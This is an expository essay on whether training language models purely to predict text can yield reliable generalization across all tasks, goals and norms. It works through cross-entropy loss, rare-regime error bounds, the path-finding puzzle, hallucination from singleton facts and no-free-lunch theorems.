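# Can Predictive Learning Alone Produce Universally Reliable Generalization?

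## The claim, its terms and its possible readings

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers run the program over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Nearly all the chatbots and coding agents in use today began with this kind of training.

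Some researchers argue that a system trained only to predict can be competent only relative to the data it trained on. They say it will never be reliable on every task, for every goal and by every standard of correctness, however much text and computing power it is given. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "every" and "only to predict" mean, and the two sides often use these terms differently.

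### Training a model to predict

Take a document that contains "She put the kettle on the stove." The model receives the words up to the second "the" and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary: perhaps 0.4 on "stove", 0.1 on "table", a sliver on "parliament". The penalty for this guess is the negative logarithm of the probability on the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.4 costs about 0.92 and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Written out, following *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), it is

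$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x is a text of |x| tokens, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it.

D is the training distribution, the probability distribution that theorists assume the training text came from. For a model trained only on weather reports, D assigns a fair probability to "rain spreading from the west" and almost none to a sonnet. Nobody can write D down, and developers have only a finite collection of documents, so *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the training loss over that collection.

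A trained model generates text by picking a token according to its predicted probabilities, appending it and predicting again. This process gives the model a probability distribution over whole texts. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) measures the model's quality by the total variation distance between that distribution and D. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. A perfect predictor generates texts with the same probabilities as D, so its output reflects truth and good conduct only to the extent that D does.

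This stage produces a base model. Companies usually then post-train it, which means training it further on instructions, on people's preferences among answers, or on rewards for correct solutions. Post-training uses far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 45 billion tokens of post-training data for Olmo 3, an openly released model family, a ratio of about 130 to one. "Predictive learning" means training a model only to assign high probability to observed data, so it includes the training that produces the base model but not post-training.

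### Reliability, goals and norms

Generalization is performance on cases that were not in the training data. If the weather model writes a sensible report for a day not included in that data, it generalizes in-distribution, because the new case comes from the same source. If someone asks it to summarise a tax ruling, the case comes from a different distribution, and its performance there is out-of-distribution generalization. Any difference between the distribution in training and the one in use is a distribution shift. A changing climate, for example, would cause a much subtler shift than a move from weather reports to tax rulings.

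A system is reliable if it meets a stated standard of success, at a stated rate, over a stated set of cases. For example, it might have to read the correct dose off 999 in every 1,000 prescriptions from a given hospital. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) takes its criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and a limit on how much harm a failure does. A good average success rate is not enough to meet these criteria. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks, but one always fails on the same tenth while the other fails at random. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only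 small gains in reliability. It tested agents that act through tools, so the result doesn't measure what prediction can do by itself, but it does show that a rising accuracy score does not establish reliability.

A regime is a setting with its own kind of input, its own goal and its own norm. Emergency medicine and advertising are two examples. The goal is what a decision is meant to achieve, written as a utility function (a score for each outcome) or as a loss. A farmer and a wedding planner can read the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain, act in opposite ways, and both be right, because a wet day is worse for one than for the other. The norm is the standard for which answers or actions count as correct or acceptable. For example, every claim in an encyclopedia needs a source. Norms can be quite arbitrary. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test built on 48 "silly norms" that a community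 enforces without stating them, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

### The argument in five steps

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Next-token training minimises an average loss, and the average runs over one distribution of text.
2. The data that stand in for this distribution are finite.
3. So a low loss assures good performance, at most, relative to that distribution.
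4. Regimes differ in their inputs, their goals and their norms.
5. So prediction alone cannot yield reliability in all of them.

Step 1 is true by definition, though "one distribution" can be broad. A mixture of weather reports, sonnets and tax rulings is one distribution. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described pre-training data in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He also called the data "very clearly finite", which is step 2, and some developers publish the figures. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts that model's training text at about 12.5 trillion tokens, the latest of them collected in March 2026, so it includes nothing written after that month.

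Step 3 needs the qualifier "without further assumptions", because an assumption about how tasks are built can yield a guarantee that extends beyond D. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) proves a bound on error outside the training distribution for compositional tasks, which are long tasks made up of smaller steps. If the model has low error on each kind of step in training, then its error on a new combination of steps is at most the sum of those errors plus a term for the complexity of the model class. The bound does not by itself guarantee against drift, where a model conditions on its own earlier mistakes.

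Hardly anyone would dispute step 4, and the differences it describes can stay hidden during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training distribution, but they predict different labels in a case that would fool the engineer.

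Several people make this argument from different starting points. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human behaviour never provides the fixed distribution that learning requires. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system "general" is meaningless until someone specifies a distribution of tasks. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), said in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that predicting tokens is not a substantive goal because it doesn't change anything in the world, and that gradient descent alone will not make a model generalize well. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that developers must train a pure language model for every situation it may encounter.

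On the other side, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend an ideal predictor that no computable predictor can beat by much unless its code already contains information about the data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks that systems of the present kind can in principle learn anything computable, though in January 2026 he called them "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers narrower support. It proves that minimising next-token loss leads to models whose output is statistically indistinguishable from the data source over stretches of many tokens, so training on one token at a time can capture longer-range structure. The proof does not cover how the model behaves away from that source.

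### Lacking a guarantee and being bound to fail

Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. Step 3 is about what a low loss guarantees, whereas step 5 is a stronger kind of claim, about what prediction can and cannot produce.

An experiment by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, illustrates the gap. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then prompted the model with openings such as "abaa", which already break the order rule. These openings have probability zero in the training distribution, so the loss is the same whatever the model writes next, and the objective doesn't favour keeping the counts equal. The model still kept them equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged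 over 20 training runs, compared with 0% for an untrained model.

Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. They also trained two more models with extra helpful or poisoned data. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the counts equal. So minimal test loss guaranteed neither success nor failure here. A rate of 43.7% is also too low to call the model reliable.

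To show that a system must fail, one has to identify a regime where it cannot get the information needed for the right answer, or where some other obstacle is certain to prevent it from answering correctly. One such regime is enough to refute a claim of universality. How easy it is to find one depends on what "universal" means.

### What "universal" and "alone" can mean

In its broadest sense, "universal" covers every logically possible task, meaning any pairing of inputs with correct answers, even an arbitrary one. For example, the correct answers to a million questions could be set by rolling a fair die. A learner that has seen half of the answers can then do no better than chance on the other half, whether it learns by prediction or by any other method.

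A narrower meaning covers every computable pattern, that is, every regularity that some program could generate. This includes the digits of π but almost certainly not an endless record of die throws. LeCun and Hassabis argued over roughly this point in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, and Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning, but his claim was about what the architecture could learn given enough time, memory and data. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* cites a supporting mathematical result, that next-token predictors can approximate any efficiently computable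 function. That result covers what such predictors can express, but not whether training on a particular finite text will find the right weights.

Most people care about a third reading, which covers every task that people will actually set. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping generality as an aim in favour of systems that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". Whether prediction can produce such systems depends on how closely the tasks resemble what people have already written down and, where they differ, on the model's inductive bias. Theorems about arbitrary tasks don't settle this. LeCun worries about the long tail of questions that no training set includes.

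"Alone" can also be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a base model with fixed weights receives only the question. The looser reading allows a well-chosen prompt, which can contain instructions or worked examples. The model may adapt to the task from these without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Its training is still pure prediction, but a person has added information about the task.

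An even looser reading includes predictors that later get feedback, tools such as a search engine, or rewards. LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and have a second network rate them are "no longer pure LLMs". People still commonly call them next-token predictors because they emit one token at a time. How much the later stages contribute is unsettled. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) models post-training as a reweighting of the base model's distribution towards continuations with a higher estimated reward. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* similarly cites evidence that the common forms of post-training mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first attempt. If post-training does no more than this, prediction accounts for most of what finished products can do, but if rewards add new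 abilities, the success of those products is only weak evidence of what prediction alone can achieve.

The "brimble" norm shows how much the claim depends on these choices. Suppose the members of an online forum always write "brimble" for "because" and delete any post that uses "because", and suppose "brimble" appears nowhere in a model's training text. A frozen base model that sees only a question from the forum will write "because" and break the rule practically every time. For that model, the forum proves that prediction alone cannot be reliable in every regime. If the prompt also contains thirty posts from the forum, nothing in next-token training stops a model from continuing their pattern, so the forum no longer proves the claim. A model that learned from the deletions could also pick up the rule.

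In a second version of the forum, a moderator draws a new word by lot every midnight and tells no one. At one minute past midnight, no prompt helps the model, and a member of ten years does no better. If "every regime" includes this forum, the claim is true again, but it now applies to anyone who has to guess, not just to the model.

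## What minimising prediction error does and does not determine

A low next-token loss constrains a model's behaviour on some inputs but not on others. A short derivation shows exactly which inputs, at least for a model that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real models do not reach it, and some of their errors are not caused by unfamiliar input.

### The two parts of the loss

Suppose that in a large collection of weather reports, the words "tomorrow will be" precede "wet" 70% of the time and "dry" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly 0.7 and 0.3 still has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), because those words don't determine which one follows. A model that predicts 0.5 for each word has an average loss of 0.693 nats. Of that, 0.611 comes from the uncertainty in the reports themselves, and the remaining 0.082 comes from the model's wrong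 probabilities.

The same split works for whole texts. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the training distribution and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Since q(x) is the product of the model's next-token probabilities, adding up the penalties for every token gives −log q(x). Average this over texts drawn from p, then add and subtract log p(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

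The first term is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by bringing q closer to p.

The divergence also splits up by prefix, meaning the text that the model has read so far:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

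Each prefix s contributes the mismatch between the true and predicted next-token probabilities, multiplied by how often s occurs. If p(s) is above zero, the ideal model must match the data's conditional probabilities after s. If p(s) is zero, the term is zero, and the model can continue s in any way without increasing the prediction error. The opening "abaa" in the experiment by Reizinger and colleagues was a prefix with zero probability.

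Minimising cross-entropy also discourages leaving things out much more strongly than it discourages making things up. A model that gives zero probability to a text that occurs has an infinite loss. A model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense that never occurs, and is otherwise correct, has a loss only about 0.01 nats higher per text.

All of this concerns the true distribution p, whereas developers only have a sample from it. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, bound the excess loss of transformers trained on such a sample. They assume that the next token depends on patterns of language common to all documents and on a hidden context specific to each document. Under their smoothness assumptions, the excess loss on a new document shrinks as the number of training documents grows and as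 documents get longer, because a longer document reveals more of its own context. The bound applies only if the new document comes from the same distribution as the training documents. Their model of text is also quite idealised, because it rules out the near-zero probabilities that most words have at any given point in a sentence.

### Rare regimes

Now suppose the training distribution is a mixture of regimes, each recognisable from its context. Recipes look like recipes and tax rulings look like tax rulings, so no prefix belongs to both. Let regime r supply a share w_r of the tokens, and let e_r be the model's excess loss per token there, that is, its loss above the entropy. The model's overall excess loss e is then a weighted average:

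$$e = \sum_r w_r e_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_r \le \frac{e}{w_r}$$

The inequality holds because none of the terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Equality is possible when the model is perfect in every other regime.

A model with an overall excess loss of e = 0.001 nats per token would be extremely good, but its excess loss within a regime with a share of w = 0.001 could still be as high as 1 nat per token. At that level, the model typically gives the actual next token only about 37% of the probability it should. Over a 20-token sentence, the shortfall compounds to a factor of nearly 500 million.

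The regimes have to be recognisable for this to work. If a prefix could belong to either of two regimes, the best prediction blends them, and the resulting uncertainty counts as entropy and not as the model's error. (Prompts often supply the missing clue.)

The figure of 1 nat is an upper limit, and a typical model may do far better. A share of 0.001 would still be 12.5 billion of Motif 3's 12.5 trillion training tokens, and skills from common regimes may also carry over to rare ones. But a model can have the same average loss whether it spreads its errors over all the text or concentrates them in tax rulings. Developers can't work out e from the training curve, because it shows only the total loss and they don't know the entropy of their text. They can measure the loss on tax rulings separately if they think to do so.

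### From single tokens to long passages

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala prove perhaps the strongest guarantee available for this kind of training.

The guarantee is based on a test in which the model receives the opening of a real document and writes the next k tokens. A distinguisher is a program that reads the opening, followed by either the model's k tokens or the real ones, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a bracket stays open or a sum is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over openings from the training distribution. If no distinguisher up to a certain size has an advantage above ε, the model is ε-indistinguishable from the data over k tokens.

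The proof turns every successful distinguisher into a better predictor:

1. Suppose some distinguisher has advantage α. Make each continuation that it flags less likely by a factor of e^(−α), and rescale the probabilities so that they still sum to one.
2. This correction lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k, and a slightly larger network can carry it out.
3. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the given size can have an advantage above ε.
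4. The loss starts at no more than the logarithm of the vocabulary size and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of increases in size can bring a drop that large. If developers pick the starting size at random from a long enough range, then with probability at least 0.9 they need to train only two models.

If the training documents contain correct derivations of up to k tokens, and a small network (the distinguisher) could verify them, then minimising next-token loss produces a model whose derivations pass the check almost as often as the real ones, to within ε. Nobody has to build the distinguisher or know what it checks. The required model size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguisher, and it doesn't depend on document length.

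The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. It does not bound the number of documents needed. The running time of the resulting network can also grow exponentially with k, and Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some data. Their example is documents that state a large number and then list its prime factors. A person can easily write such documents by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that processes text from left to right receives the product first and has to factor it to predict the factors, which most computer scientists believe is intractable for large numbers.

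This guarantee also doesn't cover rare regimes. The advantage is an average over openings, so if tax rulings make up 0.001 of them, a distinguisher that flags only tax rulings can't have an advantage above 0.001. If ε is 0.01, the model could get every tax ruling wrong and still meet the theorem's bound.

What a predictor can learn depends heavily on what its training documents spell out. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even linear next-token predictors can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function from the right dataset. That dataset must include the intermediate steps, so that each step is easy to predict from the ones before. In one of Malach's experiments, a fairly simple network with 775 million weights, without the attention layers of a transformer, learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked examples.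 However, the theorem relies on a dataset chosen to suit the function, and ordinary text often gives the answer without the intermediate steps.

### A task that next-token training fails

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle to show what can go wrong when the intermediate reasoning is missing. Several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point, and each point is named with a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards, because only one link leads into the goal and only one leads into each point between the start and the goal.

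Suppose the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. In standard next-token training, the model is given the correct preceding numbers when it predicts each number, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 6, it only has to find the link that starts at 12. The same shortcut works for every number except 12, the first step, where the model has to identify which of the paths ends at 2.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They argue that the model learns the shortcut quickly under gradient descent, after which the later numbers provide no further training signal. The model then has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. That signal is all-or-nothing, since a search with even one wrong stage usually gives a useless answer. If the model has |C| candidate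 operations for each of l stages, it may have to try on the order of |C|^l combinations.

The experiments confirmed this. The experimenters trained two transformers and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, until each got all of its training examples (up to 200,000) right. On new graphs from the same distribution, the models found the correct path about one time in d, the rate expected from guessing among d paths. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

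In the path puzzle, the model never becomes a good predictor of the first step, so checking its work and backtracking would help little. This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has more than an 86% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still be an excellent next-token predictor, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct its errors.

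The puzzle is consistent with the algebra above. Any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor for the puzzle exists, and it has the lowest loss. A model that guesses between two paths incurs an extra loss of 0.69 nats on the first step of each new graph. The objective therefore favours the right answer here, unlike in the case of prefixes with zero probability, but gradient descent doesn't find the perfect predictor.

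Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two fixes. In the first, they replaced the correct earlier numbers with dummy tokens during training, which makes the shortcut impossible. In most cases the models then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new ones. In the second, the model wrote the path backwards, from goal to start. This made the puzzle much easier, and even models trained from scratch could solve it.

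Later researchers found that predicting a little further ahead can be enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on graphs with two paths of five points each. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they used. Training the model to predict the next two tokens at each position raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. Both kinds of model produced one token at a time at test time, so the difference came from training.

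Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves assigning true or false to variables to make a formula true. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer, that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own learning signal. That layer learns to focus on the goal, and the second then finds the point that leads to it.

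Training a model to predict two or more tokens ahead does not solve every version of the puzzle. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained on the order in which upcoming tokens appear solved them perfectly. All of these methods train only on the observed text, so the puzzle is evidence against one way of training predictors and much weaker evidence against predictive learning in general.

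The failure may not even be strong evidence against next-token training. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) first confirmed the failure with 100 million freshly generated examples on graphs of only nine points, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. He then made small changes to the examples, most of which kept the ordinary next-token objective. Models did better when he masked some of the earlier numbers, mixed paths of different lengths, or set the goal at a random point along the path instead of always at the end. Models trained on branching trees even learned to solve the original star-shaped graphs, which models trained on the star-shaped graphs themselves had not.

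Frydenlund attributes these successes to the smaller problems that the changes introduce. A goal two steps away is easy to find, and the method for finding it is part of the method for finding a goal five steps away. The original puzzle includes only the full problem. He also found that models often failed to trace the right path even when they already had it and no choices remained, which suggests that the difficulty isn't really about planning.

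None of his methods kept working as the graphs grew, and small details of the set-up strongly affected the results. When he used a fixed set of examples and other settings from the original experiment, setting the goal at a random point worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also describes the fixed set of 200,000 examples as harder than a fresh supply of graphs.

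Ordinary next-token training succeeded in a version of the task where the model memorises the graph instead of seeing it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained each model to memorise the links of a single huge graph, one at a time. They also showed it some complete paths and tested it on others. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, models predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when the experimenters removed the later steps from the training signal.

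A model could memorise the links as a lookup table, and finding the first step would then require chaining up to ten lookups. The trained models instead stored the points of each path close together in their internal representation, so the right first step was the one nearest to the goal. Both methods fit the training data equally well, so the loss doesn't explain why the models learn the more useful one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also ruled out several other obvious explanations. Inductive bias determines the choice, as it did with the strings of a's and b's, and in this case it happens to help.

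Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but didn't test, that the same failure affects richer tasks such as writing stories. If a novel opens with a conflict and reveals the backstory later, the author has to decide on the backstory first. Small changes to the examples can make the puzzle learnable, and ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, so there is reason to doubt that the failure carries over in full. But the puzzle does show that a model can see plenty of data from exactly the right distribution, train on an objective that rewards the right answer, and still do no better than chance.

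### Facts that appear only once

Other in-distribution errors come from a lack of information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them is no help with the next one. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. They then look at the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With probability of at least 99%, the model's rate of false answers satisfies

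$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, at least 18% of the model's responses will be false. The questions come from the same distribution as in training, and the training data contain no errors at all.

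The singleton rate appears because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday examples concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will concern people who never appeared in the examples, and a model can only guess their birthdays.

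The model could also decline to answer, but the cross-entropy loss discourages this. δ roughly compares how much probability the model and the data place on the answers that the model considers likely. If the two amounts differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so a model near the minimum has a small δ. Such a model has to state birthdays about as often as the writers of its training text do, and those writers mostly knew the dates they were writing down.

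Kalai and colleagues accordingly hold that such errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else and so never states a falsehood. By the theorem it must be badly calibrated, so it would be a poor predictor of text, but this would not matter to someone asking for a person's birthday. No learner can know a random fact it has never seen, but a base model gives a confident false answer because it imitates text by people who did know such facts. Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text, whether or not it works token by token.

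A model that abstains too often isn't much use, and further training doesn't automatically teach a model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess therefore always scores at least as well as abstaining, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

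### Staying valid and covering everything

A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating a few safe sentences, but then it would leave out most of what there is to say. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that in many settings a learner can't fully avoid both faults, even with unlimited data.

In this setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages and receives random examples from one of them, K, without being told which. It must then generate new strings. A learner is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid approaches zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string in K approaches one.

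Suppose a railway numbers its tickets 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Either every number is valid or the railway has withdrawn exactly one, and nobody says which. A learner has seen a million genuine tickets, but not number 7,412. That number may have been withdrawn, or it may just not have come up yet. If the learner prints it, the ticket may be invalid, and if it refuses, it may be leaving out a valid one. More tickets may settle whether 7,412 is valid, but there will always be other numbers that haven't appeared.

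The general theorem depends on whether a learner could identify K, meaning that after finitely many examples it settles on the right language for good. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if identification is impossible for a list of candidates, no generator in a very broad class can have both consistency and breadth. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, even if it calls on other tools between tokens. Identification is impossible for most interesting lists of candidates. Letting the learner miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help, at least if its set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing.

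When the candidates can be listed, consistency without breadth is always possible, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. Cross-entropy favours breadth instead, because it gives an infinite penalty for omitting a text that occurs and only a small one for allowing a text that doesn't.

The strict definitions limit what the theorem implies about practice. A generator is inconsistent if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable. A typical language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it is inconsistent by this standard unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will produce something false, and the singleton bound is more informative about that.

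The impossibility depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. If it also receives invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list of candidate languages. In the railway example, someone would eventually show the learner the withdrawn ticket, labelled as invalid. Text collected for next-token training rarely comes with such labels, though people who correct a model's answers after training can supply them.

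## Why no learner succeeds on every logically possible task

Most of the failures in the previous section had a remedy, such as a different objective, different examples or labels for invalid strings. On the broadest reading of "universal", which includes arbitrary tasks, no remedy exists, because every learner fails on some task whenever its examples leave an input unseen. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and the simplest one can be proved by counting.

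### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict what 0 goes to.

Most people would say 0. We can check how much the data support this answer by treating the function as a table with 19 rows, one for each input, and a number from 0 to 18 in each row.

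1. The observations fill three rows and leave 16 empty. Each empty row can hold any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 tables fit the data, or about 288 quintillion.
2. Write a 7 in the row for input 0. Fifteen rows are still empty, so 19^15 of the fitting tables have a 7 there, or about 15 quintillion.
3. The count is the same for every other number, so each of the 19 possible answers is correct in exactly one nineteenth of the fitting tables.
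4. The learner sees the same three observations whichever of these tables is the true one. Whatever it answers, it is right for one table in 19.

If there are n inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and k^(n−m−1) of them, or 1/k, give any particular answer at an unseen input. This fraction doesn't depend on how the learner reaches its answer, so a bigger network or more computing power can't change it.

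The function f(x) = x still seems like a better guess than most. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with a rival, f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The rival also fits all three observations, but it sends 0 to 9. Family size gives no reason to prefer the line, because the rival belongs to both large and small families. It is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three, enough for some to fit any three points by luck, whereas there are only 361 straight lines. But it is also one of just 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². A preference for low degree doesn't work in general either, because it does very badly on some other simple functions, such as rounding down to the nearest ten. The learner needs an inductive bias that these three observations don't supply.

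All learners tie here because an answer counts only as right or wrong. Under cross-entropy, the best learner is one that learns nothing and always gives every number a probability of 1/19. Its loss is always about 2.94 nats, while a learner that puts 0.9 on the answer 0 and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 4.93 nats over the fitting tables.

### Learning from earlier problems

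People rarely come to a problem with no experience. Someone who has seen a hundred functions, all simple, will expect the next one to be simple too. Similarly, a language model is trained on trillions of tokens before anyone asks it a question. A learner might seem able to get its inductive bias from this experience.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument rules this out. There are 19^19 possible tables, which can be numbered, so a series of problems is a function from positions in the series to table numbers. A learner that has seen the first hundred tables in full has observed a hundred values of this function. Among all the series that begin with those hundred tables, every possible table is equally common in position 101. Nearly all possible tables have no pattern, so in nearly all of these series the 101st table has none, however simple the first hundred were.

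They also describe a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one function, and the population contains every possible function. Each day brings a single input, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population was an even mix of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will get through the fourth day, the rate expected by chance. The survivors do better only if functions like f(x) = x were unusually common at the start.

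This is a modern form of a problem David Hume raised in 1748. Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic alone can't justify it, because the next case could be different without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because arguing that nature will be regular since it has been so far already assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

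David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer brought the problem into machine learning in the 1990s. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate their results with a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of guessing. Each way of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A learner who expects tomorrow to be like today therefore does no better across all eight histories than one who expects the opposite.

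Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One of his examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between methods by testing them on data held back from training. On average, it does no better than choosing the method that does worst on that data.

### Most tasks have no pattern

Wolpert's result averages over all functions with equal weight. Choosing a table at random from all 19^19 is the same as rolling a 19-sided die once for each row, so the rows a learner has seen carry no information about the others, and all learners predict the unseen rows equally well on average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise traces the impossibility of learning to the assumption that all distributions are equally likely.

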